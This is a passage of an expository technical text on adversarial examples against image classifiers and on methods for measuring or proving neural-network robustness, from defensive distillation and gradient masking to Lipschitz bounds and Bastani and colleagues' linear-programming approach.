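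Comparing the methods by Euclidean norm puts the gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because it moves every pixel by the same amount. Its changes on the CIFAR-10 network were five times as large as DeepFool's in that norm, but three times as large in L∞. The paper's summary also overstates the result when it claims that a change 1,000 times smaller than the image fools the best ImageNet networks. The average changes were still tiny, but they were about 1/370 the size of the image for one network and 1/530 for GoogLeNet.

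Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool may not find the shortest change, and the one-input network from the first section shows why. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the slope is −0.25, so DeepFool extends that slope in a straight line to x = 4, where the label becomes B. The distance 4 is a correct upper limit on ρ, but the true value is 17/12, because a closer region labeled B lies on the other side of x = 0.

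Distance can also mean the number of pixels that change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, computed how each output of a network responds to each pixel and arranged the results in a "saliency map". From the map, their attack picks the two pixels that best raise the score of a chosen wrong label while lowering the scores of the other labels. It sets both pixels to full intensity, recomputes the map, and continues until the network gives the chosen label or the attack has changed 14.5% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits, and 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. A successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

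An adversarial example gives an upper bound on ρ in every norm, since its distance from the original can be measured in any of them, but the bound may be useless. Turning 32 blank pixels fully on is a small change by pixel count but the largest possible change in L∞. These examples therefore provide almost no information about whether the network is robust in the L∞ boxes that verifiers usually check. An average distortion doesn't bound ρ at a particular image either, because that requires an adversarial example for that image.

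Papernot and colleagues also asked 349 people, recruited online, to identify the altered digits, because by definition people must still read an adversarial example correctly. When no more than about 14% of the pixels were altered, participants named 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. When more pixels were altered, they named 71% correctly. So most of the altered images were adversarial examples, but a few had probably become ambiguous to people too.

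### Printed and photographed images

All of these attacks fed exact pixel values to the classifier. An attacker can't control pixels that precisely when the input comes from a camera, and such small changes could plausibly have disappeared in a photograph. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the photographs and gave them to the Inception v3 classifier. They took the photographs by hand in ordinary indoor light and made no effort to help the changes survive.

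When the fast gradient sign method changed pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255, the classifier got 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images right, almost the same as the 36.3% before printing. It got 79.8% of the photographed originals right. It therefore misclassified about two thirds of the altered photographs, but also a fifth of the unaltered ones, so only the difference of about 43 percentage points can be attributed to the attack.

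More refined attacks survived printing and photography less well. Kurakin and colleagues also altered images in many small steps toward the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. This cut accuracy to 1% on the digital images, but accuracy on the photographs was 60%, compared with 71.1% for the originals. Printing and photography disturb the exact pixel values on which subtle changes depend. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a 2024 follow-up to the experiment, found that printing destroyed the effect of purely digital attacks, while attacks that accounted for the printer and camera often reduced accuracy to zero.

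A misclassified photograph is weaker evidence about local robustness than a misclassified digital file. The file shows that the network is not locally robust at the original image. Printing and photographing the file can change pixels by far more than 16 levels, so the photograph may lie outside the norm ball around that image. The photograph still shows that the camera and classifier together can fail.

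### Why test accuracy gave no warning

By 2016 these attacks had produced many thousands of counterexamples that anyone could check, from networks that did well on standard tests. It would have been less worrying if better networks had been harder to fool, because progress in accuracy would then have solved the problem. The MNIST classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues suggested otherwise. The last column gives the average distortion that made each classifier wrong on every training image:

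| Classifier | Test error | Distortion needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, light penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| One-layer autoencoder with linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The classifier with the highest test error took the most distortion to fool, and the two most accurate ones were about as easy to fool as the lightly penalised linear model. Six classifiers on one dataset can't establish a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but they show that a low test error doesn't guarantee a large ρ.

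The error on a test set estimates how often a network will fail on other images of the same kind. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they hardly ever appear in a test set, yet lie close to almost every image in it. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which are scattered everywhere among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed that the examples are scattered this way, because when they moved an image steadily in a harmful direction, the wrong label persisted over a long stretch. On either view, testing on more images of the usual kind wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would adding random noise to them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images in either of the two-layer networks in the table, though a smaller change in a harmful direction caused an error on every image.

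Anyone who relies on a tested system assumes that good behaviour on one input is evidence of good behaviour on nearly identical inputs. Adversarial examples undermined that assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with this weakness to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data and fake elsewhere, and concluded that a network can label test data correctly without understanding the task. Papernot and colleagues described a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign. The car was hypothetical, since they had attacked only classifiers of handwritten digits, but high test accuracy in its sign reader could not have ruled out the failure.

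Ten years later, high accuracy still does not guarantee robustness. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% when each pixel value may change by up to 8 levels out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every allowed change. Attacks normally give only an upper limit on it, because they can miss adversarial examples, but when that limit is 0%, the robust accuracy must be exactly 0%.

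## Why a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists

An attack runs the network on a finite number of images, often a few hundred, while local robustness is a claim about every image in the norm ball. One image with a different label disproves the claim and gives an upper bound on ρ. If all the tested images keep the original label, the other images in the ball are still unchecked, so a failed attack gives no bound on ρ.

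A failed attack proves that no adversarial example exists only if there is a reason why the untried images must behave like the ones it tried. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that, for a linear classifier, a fast gradient sign step of size ε from an image x reaches the worst point in the L∞ box around x. If the label doesn't change there, it doesn't change anywhere in the box. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x describes only the linear region that contains x, so this argument doesn't apply beyond that region.

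Goodfellow and Papernot point out that testing gives only a lower bound on a classifier's failure rate, while a security guarantee needs an upper bound. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said of ordinary software that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". If an attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 test images, for example, at least 300 of the images have an adversarial example nearby, but the true number could be as high as 1,000.

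This limitation mattered little in the early experiments on undefended networks, because the attacks nearly always succeeded. Goodfellow and Papernot write that classifiers were so easy to break that tests were enough to expose their flaws. The limitation matters when someone claims that a network is robust, because the evidence is then usually a list of failed attacks.

Goodfellow and Papernot don't apply the argument consistently. In the same article, they introduce CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and claim that high accuracy against one of these attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". Using a shared library rules out a bug in the researcher's own code as the reason an attack failed, but a correctly programmed attack can still miss an adversarial example by searching in the wrong place.

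### A pocket that the gradient misses

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, as it does on the one-input network where DeepFool found only the farther boundary. At x = 0, g decreases to the right, so a gradient-sign step of size 3 lands at x = 3, where g is 0.25 and the label is still A. The attack fails, but x = −1.5, half as far away to the left, lies in the pocket with label B.

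Taking many small steps instead of one large one doesn't help. The slope is −0.25 all the way from 0 to 3, so the small steps end in the same place.

Restarting from random points helps. Between −3 and −1, g falls toward −1.5, so small steps from any point there lead into the pocket. Small steps from any point between −1 and 3 lead to 3 instead. A random start between −3 and 3 therefore succeeds one time in three, and the probability that ten independent starts all fail is only 1.7%.

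We can calculate that probability only because we know the shape of g. Someone who sees ten failures on an unfamiliar network can't tell whether the starting points that lead to an adversarial example fill a third of the ball, a billionth of it, or none.

### Defensive distillation

In 2015 and 2016, a prominent defence passed its tests for reasons that had little to do with ρ. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, changed how a network learns to turn its scores into probabilities. Classifiers usually do this with the softmax function. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, label i gets the probability

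pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Defensive distillation starts by training a network at a high temperature and recording the probabilities it gives each training image, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, but runs at temperature 1 in use. Papernot and colleagues hoped this second network would respond more smoothly to small changes in its input.

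They tested it with their saliency-map attack, which gave up after changing 112 pixels. For each dataset, they tried to turn 100 images into each of the nine wrong labels. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
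| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also reported that the MNIST network had become 790% more robust, because the average share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. But 14.08% of 784 pixels is about 110, just under the attack's limit of 112, so the figure probably reflects mainly the point at which the attack stopped.

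Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also resisted the fast gradient sign method, a test quite different from the one it had already passed.

#### Why the attacks failed

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained what was happening in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network that has to produce confident probabilities at temperature 100 learns scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. The absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a distilled one. When the network runs at temperature 1, the softmax no longer divides these scores by 100, so it gives the top label almost all the probability.

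Suppose there are two labels whose scores differ by 2. The lower-scoring label gets a probability of about 12%, and a small change to the image will change that probability. If the scores differ by 200, the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction in which to change the image.

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which score is highest, so every label and the value of ρ stay the same. A distilled network is newly trained, so its ρ may differ from the original network's, but a vanished gradient is not evidence that it does.

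The saliency-map attack can also work from the raw scores, which don't vanish. But it then gives every change in a score equal weight, even for labels so unlikely that the change makes no difference. Larger scores made this weakness worse.

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the scores by the temperature T before applying the softmax, and they also changed the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45. Because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, the comparison doesn't show that distillation made networks more vulnerable, but it gives no evidence that distillation protected them.

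In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they built new attacks for three measures of distance. All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The average distances for a randomly chosen wrong label were:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
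| Euclidean | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The paper concludes that distillation adds almost no value. That fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where two of the distances rose by about 80%. Each distance is only an upper bound on the minimum, so the distilled network may have been somewhat more robust, or the attack may have done somewhat worse against it. When Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the temperature had no relation to the Euclidean distance (the correlation was −0.05), although the old attack's success rate fell as sharply as before.

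One result remained unexplained. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner had rescaled the scores.

#### Gradient masking

Researchers call this kind of false protection gradient masking. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain it with a thought experiment in which a classifier that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image now leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats as it did before.

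An attacker can get round the missing gradient by attacking a substitute network, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors. Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation in a similar way. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and when they set that confidence high enough, nearly all of the examples fooled the distilled network too. The defence's supporters conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers can evade the original method, and proposed a variant.

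### Later defences

Distillation was an early example of a defence that was later broken. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers broke ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, then seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, then thirteen more published between 2018 and 2020. In each case they used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. The seven conference defences had all relied on obscured gradients.

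Some newer defences use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise, to clean an image before classifying it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original result for one such system, DiffPure, as 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, Kassis and colleagues found that such tests had computed the gradient through the diffusion steps incorrectly. They also built a stronger attack, DiffBreak. When *TARO* (2026) applied a version of DiffBreak to two standard purification methods, robust accuracy fell to 0.0%.

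That 0.0% doesn't directly refute the 70.64%, because this version of DiffBreak limits its changes by how similar the changed image looks to the original, not by a norm ball. The adversarial examples it finds may therefore lie outside the region that the earlier test covered. The incorrect gradients are the better reason to doubt the 70.64%.

One check can reveal a weak attack even when nobody has a stronger one. If every pixel may take any value, the "ball" contains every possible image, including images of every other class, so a competent attack should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, applied this check to a standard type of image network. After one iterative attack, the network still classified 16% of the images correctly, so the attack had missed counterexamples that certainly existed for those images.

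Some defences hold up under attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One failed when the attack used substitute gradients, while two that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, has also held up for years, though *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Years of failed attacks by skilled people are better evidence of robustness than one failed attack by the defence's inventors, but they do not prove that no adversarial example exists.

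Finding a stronger attack used to require an expert, but AI agents can now do some of the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of real published ones. The other 63% cannot be counted as robust, because they had only survived that year's language models.

Researchers also have to check reported successes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-ran attacks on one defence with changes to each pixel value limited to 8 levels out of 255. In some of the successful attacks, human observers also took an altered house for a road. Such an image still disproves local robustness, but it isn't an adversarial example.

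### How close attacks come to the true minimum

One argument against needing proofs is that better attacks broke the defences, and that the best attacks now find distortions so close to the true minimum that a proof would add little. Testing this argument requires knowing the minimum distortion, which attacks can't establish. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed it for a small network in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, using Reluplex, a sound and complete solver.

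The network classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy and had three layers of 24 hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues took ten images and all nine wrong labels for each, which made 90 cases. They attacked each one with the method that Carlini and Wagner had developed against distillation. It looks for an image x′ near x that minimises

d(x, x′) + c · max(highest other score − score of the chosen label, 0),

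where d is the distance and c is a constant. The second term drops to zero once the chosen label has the highest score. The solver then looked for anything closer, using binary search to find the minimum to within 0.001.

In the L∞ norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The solver improved on the attack by 11.6% on average. Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks are close to optimal, which supports the reply.

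But the gap was larger than average in many individual cases, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. On a second network, which had undergone adversarial training, the gap for an image of a 9 ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on which wrong label the attack targeted. Gradient descent had started in a direction away from the closest adversarial example and ended at a more distant one, much as it does in the one-input network. A small step toward the closest example fixed the problem, but random steps didn't help much, and an attacker doesn't know which direction is right.

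Even an attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by about 10% can lead to the wrong conclusion about robustness. Suppose the nearest adversarial example to an image is at distance 0.038 and the attack finds one at 0.042. A robustness test at δ = 0.04 that uses this attack will pass the image, although an adversarial example exists within that distance.

The cases the solver finished had an average attack distance of 0.042, compared with 0.063 for all 90, so it mostly finished where adversarial examples were close. The accuracy of the attack in the other 52 cases is unknown. All of this evidence comes from ten images and networks with 72 hidden neurons, because exact solvers of the time could handle only a few hundred neurons.

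The solver was most useful for judging the defence. In the 35 cases that it finished on both networks, adversarial training increased the average true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. An attack could not have established this, because a larger attack distance might only mean a weaker attack. The exact distances also showed that the network had not merely overfitted to the attack used in training. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the minimum distance shrank, by 12.8% on average.

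A strong iterative attack gives a reasonable estimate of ρ for an ordinary small network whose gradients are informative, but it guarantees nothing about a particular image. Someone evaluating a new defence also can't assume that the gradients are informative, and the same kind of estimate had been badly wrong on distilled networks.

### What random sampling can guarantee

Another reply is that testing random points can produce an upper bound on the share of the ball that has a different label. If that share is p, then n random points all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When 3,000 random points all keep the original label, we can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. This guarantee doesn't depend on gradients.

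Random sampling works well even on the one-input network. The pocket takes up 1/36 of the interval from −3 to 3, so the chance that 200 random points all miss it is less than 0.4%.

In high dimensions, however, a region can be very close to x and still occupy almost none of the ball. The linear MNIST classifier from the previous section has 784 weights of 0.05 or −0.05 and a score of 2 at x, so ρ is 0.051. In the L∞ box of radius 0.06, the most harmful change lowers the score by 0.06 × 39.2 ≈ 2.35, enough to change the label. A random change in the same box typically moves the score by about 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, shows that less than one part in 10¹²³ of the box has the wrong label. No feasible number of random samples would find that part, but a single gradient step does.

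In this example, the conclusion that p is below 0.1% is correct, but a low p doesn't protect against an attacker, who chooses the input instead of drawing it at random.

Goodfellow and Papernot discuss a similar guarantee for test error. Statistical learning theory can show that a classifier's error on new data is unlikely to exceed some limit. This guarantee usually covers only data from the same source as the training set, and the limit is often too loose for engineers to use. Sampling is suitable when the threat is random, such as noise in a camera's sensor, and the samples follow the same distribution as the noise.

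Sampling can also support a worst-case guarantee through randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. This label provably stays the same within some radius of the image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the proven radius is usually smaller than changes people can't see, and that the method takes a lot of computation. The proof covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still have adversarial examples within that radius.

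### A guarantee from the layer norms

Szegedy and colleagues gave an argument that covers every point in a ball without searching for any of them. It limits how much each layer can enlarge a change. A ReLU layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights and b the biases. If the input changes by r, then Wx + b changes by Wr. The operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so Wr is at most ‖W‖ times as long as r. Applying a ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart. The layer's output therefore changes by at most

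‖W‖ · ‖r‖.

The change in one layer's output is the change in the next layer's input, so the factors multiply. If f(x) is the list of scores from a network with K layers, then

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖, where L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

L is a Lipschitz constant, like the K in Zakrzewski's work on fuel gauges. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, never enlarge a change in their input, so they do not increase L.

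Szegedy and colleagues stopped there, but a lower bound on ρ takes only one more step. Let m be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The label can't change until some other score catches up with the highest one, which means that a gap of at least m has to close. If the list of scores changes by a length s, the gap between any two of them changes by at most √2 · s. Therefore, in the Euclidean norm,

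ρ ≥ m / (√2 · L).

They published a norm for each of AlexNet's five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The product is

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000,

before any factor for the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them.

Suppose AlexNet's highest score for a photograph exceeds the second highest by 10. The formula then guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value in one pixel by one step of 1/255 moves the image by 0.0039, about 440 times that radius. The guaranteed ball therefore contains no other image that an ordinary image file could store. Covering even that one-step change would require a gap of about 4,400 between the top two scores.

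The attack by Szegedy and colleagues changed AlexNet's images by an average of 0.0065 per value, or a Euclidean length of about 2.5 for a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. If the photograph in the example needed an average-sized change, and both calculations use the same pixel scale, we would know only that its ρ lies between 0.000009 and 2.5. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large L doesn't imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough one would rule them out.

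Multiplying the layer norms gives a loose bound for the one-input network. The first layer has weights 1, −1, −1 and −1, so its norm is √4 = 2. The second has weights −0.25, −3.25, 6 and −2.75, so its norm is about 7.36. The product is 14.72. Label B has a constant score of 0, so the √2 isn't needed, and the guaranteed radius at x = 0 is g(0)/14.72 ≈ 0.068. The true ρ is about 1.417, roughly 21 times as large.

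Part of the loss comes from multiplying the norms. The product allows for a change that passes through every ReLU and lines up perfectly with the second layer's weights. The large positive and negative weights partly cancel, though, and g is never steeper than 3. Using 3 instead of 14.72 would give a radius of 1/3. The rest of the loss comes from assuming the steepest slope everywhere, when g has a slope of only −0.25 around x = 0. AlexNet has eight such layers, and the product allows for the worst case in all of them at once.

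The result is weaker still for the L∞ norm. A box that lets each of 784 pixels change by ε has corners at a Euclidean distance of 28ε from its centre, so the guaranteed radius shrinks by a factor of 28. Raghunathan and colleagues compared this bound with their own on five MNIST networks, each with a single hidden layer of 500 units. Their bound came from a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. It was tighter on all five networks, but still too loose to be meaningful for networks that hadn't been trained with it in mind.

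Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising large norms during training. When Raghunathan and colleagues tried this, an iterative attack with ε = 0.1 still produced errors on more than 35% of test images. Training a network to make their own bound small worked better. The same attack produced 16% errors on that network, and the bound proved that no attack of that size could produce more than 35%. The network's true worst-case error on the test set was therefore between 16% and 35%.

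## Linear programming as a measure of robustness

An attack gives an upper bound on ρ but does not show how far that bound is above the true value. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues tried to calculate ρ more directly. They expressed its definition as an exact optimisation problem, which was far too hard to solve for a network of useful size, and then simplified it to a linear program.

Bastani and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in how researchers tested defences. Researchers usually generated adversarial examples with some attack, trained the network further on them, and ran the same attack again. If the attack succeeded less often, they concluded that the network had become more robust. Bastani and colleagues objected that the network might have overfitted, learning to resist only that attack. They gave the example of a security team about to deploy a login system based on face recognition.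 The team needs to know the risk from any attack, because an intruder may use a different one from the one used in training.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

The distance ρ describes a network at a single image. To describe the network as a whole, Bastani and colleagues defined two statistics. Both depend on a threshold ε, the largest change that still counts as small, and both refer to images x drawn at random from the same source as the test set:

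adversarial frequency φ(N, ε) = the probability that ρ(N, x) ≤ ε

adversarial severity μ(N, ε) = the average of ρ(N, x) over the images with ρ(N, x) ≤ ε

Suppose five test images have ρ equal to 4, 10, 16, 30 and 50, and ε is 20. Three of the five fall within the threshold, so the frequency is 60%. The severity is the average of 4, 10 and 16, which is 10. A smaller severity is worse because smaller changes are enough to flip the label. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important statistic and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

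Severity can appear to worsen when a network becomes more robust, as one of the six conference reviewers of Bastani and colleagues' paper pointed out. If the third image's ρ rises from 16 to 25, the frequency falls to 40%, as it should. But the severity falls from 10 to 7, although no image has become easier to attack. The reviewer suggested averaging over all the images and counting ρ as zero wherever it exceeds ε, but the average in the example would still fall, from 6 to 2.8, and a perfectly robust network would score zero. Counting ρ as ε in those cases fixes the problem, since the average then rises from 14 to 14.8.

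*Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a later short version of the work by Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, keeps the frequency and drops the severity. Frequency also remained in use longer elsewhere. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) credits the 2016 paper with "adversarial test accuracy", the share of test images that no permitted change can cause the network to misclassify. This equals one minus the frequency, except that Tjeng and colleagues count an image the network already mislabels as a failure, even though it can count as robust under the definition Bastani and colleagues use.

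### The exact problem

Both statistics require ρ, so Bastani and colleagues first wrote down constraints that describe it exactly. They gave every layer's output its own variables. A layer that computes weighted sums becomes a set of linear equations. A ReLU with input z and output y becomes an either-or constraint, as in Bollig's formula:

(z < 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

To require that the network give the input x some wrong label ℓ, they added the condition that the score of ℓ be at least as high as every other score. They proved that the constraints have a solution exactly when the network can assign ℓ to x. The last step is to minimise δ subject to all of this and

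−δ ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ δ for every pixel i,

which says that x lies within L∞ distance δ of the original image x₀. Doing this for each wrong label in turn and taking the smallest δ gives ρ.

Everything in the problem is linear except the "or" in the ReLU constraint above. The set of candidates in a linear program must be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two candidates is also a candidate. The ReLU constraint makes the set non-convex. The pairs (z, y) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy it, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0.5), doesn't, because a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0.

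Solving a separate linear program for every combination of cases is infeasible. Even the network with 72 hidden neurons that Carlini, Katz and colleagues studied has about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, which would take some 150 million years to go through at a million programs a second. Reluplex solved some of the problems on this network only because it can rule out most combinations without checking each one.

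### Searching one linear region

Bastani and colleagues chose to search a single combination. They ran the original image x₀ through the network, noted which case each ReLU was in, and threw the other case away:

- if the unit is inactive at x₀, require z ≤ 0 and y = 0;
- if the unit is active at x₀, require z ≥ 0 and y = z.

The constraints no longer contain an "or", so an ordinary LP solver can find the nearest input with label ℓ, but only within the linear region that contains x₀. Bastani and colleagues call this limit on x a convex restriction.

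The paper by Bastani and colleagues prints the rule with the two outputs swapped, so that an inactive unit passes on its negative input and an active unit outputs zero. One reviewer noticed that the conditions seemed to be switched, but the version in the conference proceedings still has the mistake. The mistake is almost certainly in the writing and not in the experiments, since the exact encoding earlier in the paper and the explanation in words are both correct. Still, anyone who programs the printed rule will get wrong results. In the one-input network from the first section, the rule would turn the score g into the constant 3.25 around x = 0, and the label B would seem not to exist.

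With the correct rule, the calculation for that network at x₀ = 0 is short. ReLU(x + 10) is active there, which requires x ≥ −10. The other three ReLUs are inactive, which requires x ≥ −1, x ≥ −1.5 and x ≥ −2. Together these leave the region x ≥ −1, where g(x) = 1 − 0.25x. The linear program is therefore

minimise δ subject to −δ ≤ x ≤ δ, −1 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 1 − 0.25x ≤ 0.

The last constraint means x ≥ 4, so the LP returns δ = 4. The true ρ is 17/12, or about 1.417. The LP's solution is optimal within the region but overestimates ρ by a factor of 2.8, because the nearest B's are to the left, starting at −17/12, just outside the region. At a threshold of ε = 2, this input would wrongly count as robust.

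#### Two shortcuts

A digit classifier has nine wrong labels, so each image should need nine linear programs, one per label. Bastani and colleagues solved only one, for the label with the second-highest score at x₀. That label is a sensible guess, but it needn't be the nearest. Suppose label A always scores 10, B scores 9 + 0.1x and C scores 5 − 5x. At x₀ = 0, A has the highest score and B the second-highest. B's score doesn't reach A's until x = 10, but C's reaches it at x = −1, so C is nearer.

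The other shortcut does not reduce accuracy. Each ReLU adds an inequality to the program, but few of these inequalities affect the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore gave the solver only the equations at first, added the inequalities that its solution violated, and solved again until none were violated. In the one-input network, the equations give g(x) = 1 − 0.25x, and the closest point to x₀ is x₀ itself. That point violates only the requirement that the label be B. Adding this requirement moves the solution to x = 4, which satisfies all the other inequalities, so the solver never needs the one that sets the edge of the region at −1. For an MNIST image, this procedure cut the time from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

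### What an answer from one region is worth

Throwing away cases can only remove candidates, so any input the LP finds is a real input with a different label, and its distance is an upper bound on ρ. Bastani and colleagues say this, and they note that their estimate of the frequency can only be too low. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper on robustness measures, accordingly groups the LP with attacks in its survey of earlier metrics, not with methods that prove lower bounds.

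The LP may also have no solution. In the one-input network, x₀ = −3 lies in a region from −10 to −2 where every label is A, so the LP is infeasible. Yet the pocket is 17/12 from x₀, the same as its distance from x = 0. An infeasible LP therefore does not rule out adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball.

Liu and colleagues include the method as ILP in their survey of verifiers and state that every algorithm in the survey is sound. But a program that declares a network robust at δ whenever the LP's distance is greater than δ is not sound. At x₀ = 0 and δ = 2, it would declare the network robust, even though x = −1.5 is a counterexample.

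The same linear program can also prove robustness, though Bastani and colleagues didn't use it that way. The LP is exact inside the region. If the region contains the whole ball of radius δ around the input, and the LP finds no point in that ball with any other label, then the network is δ-locally robust. At x₀ = 0 the region extends 1 to the left, so the LP's answer of 4 proves robustness at δ = 1. For a large network the proof would probably be worthless, because with so many ReLUs, at least one is nearly always close to switching.

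Katz and colleagues slightly misdescribe the method when they criticise it in *Reluplex*. They say it considers a neighbourhood small enough that no ReLU changes state, which makes the problem convex "at the cost of being able to verify only an approximation" of the property. Bastani and colleagues' LP actually searches the entire linear region, however far it extends, and they don't claim to verify anything. But Katz and colleagues are right to count the method among those for finding adversarial inputs and to say that the ability to verify the absence of such inputs was limited.

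When a ReLU at x₀ is exactly on the boundary between its two states, Bastani and colleagues treat it as inactive. This choice is arbitrary and can change the result a great deal. At x₀ = −1 in the one-input network, the second ReLU receives exactly 0. Treating it as inactive gives the region to the right, where the LP returns 5, while treating it as active gives the region to the left, where the LP returns the true ρ, 5/12.

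#### Is the nearest adversarial example in the same region?

Bastani and colleagues justified the restriction by citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. If linearity is the cause, they reasoned, the region to search is the one where the network is exactly linear.

Two reviewers doubted this. One wrote that a network may be approximately linear over a much larger area than the region where it is exactly linear. The other pointed out that researchers had already found adversarial examples outside that region, and that nothing guarantees the closest one is inside it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* later reported an image and its adversarial version that lay in different regions, which supports the reviewers.

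A third reviewer asked whether the method could choose between the two cases of a ReLU at random instead of always keeping the one that x₀ satisfies. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) did something close to this in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. They solved the minimisation in 400 or 500 regions per image, mostly using Euclidean distance. After finding an adversarial example, they picked random points near it and searched the regions containing them, reasoning that the border between two labels continues from one region into the next. Solving the problem in every region would give ρ exactly, but there are far too many regions.

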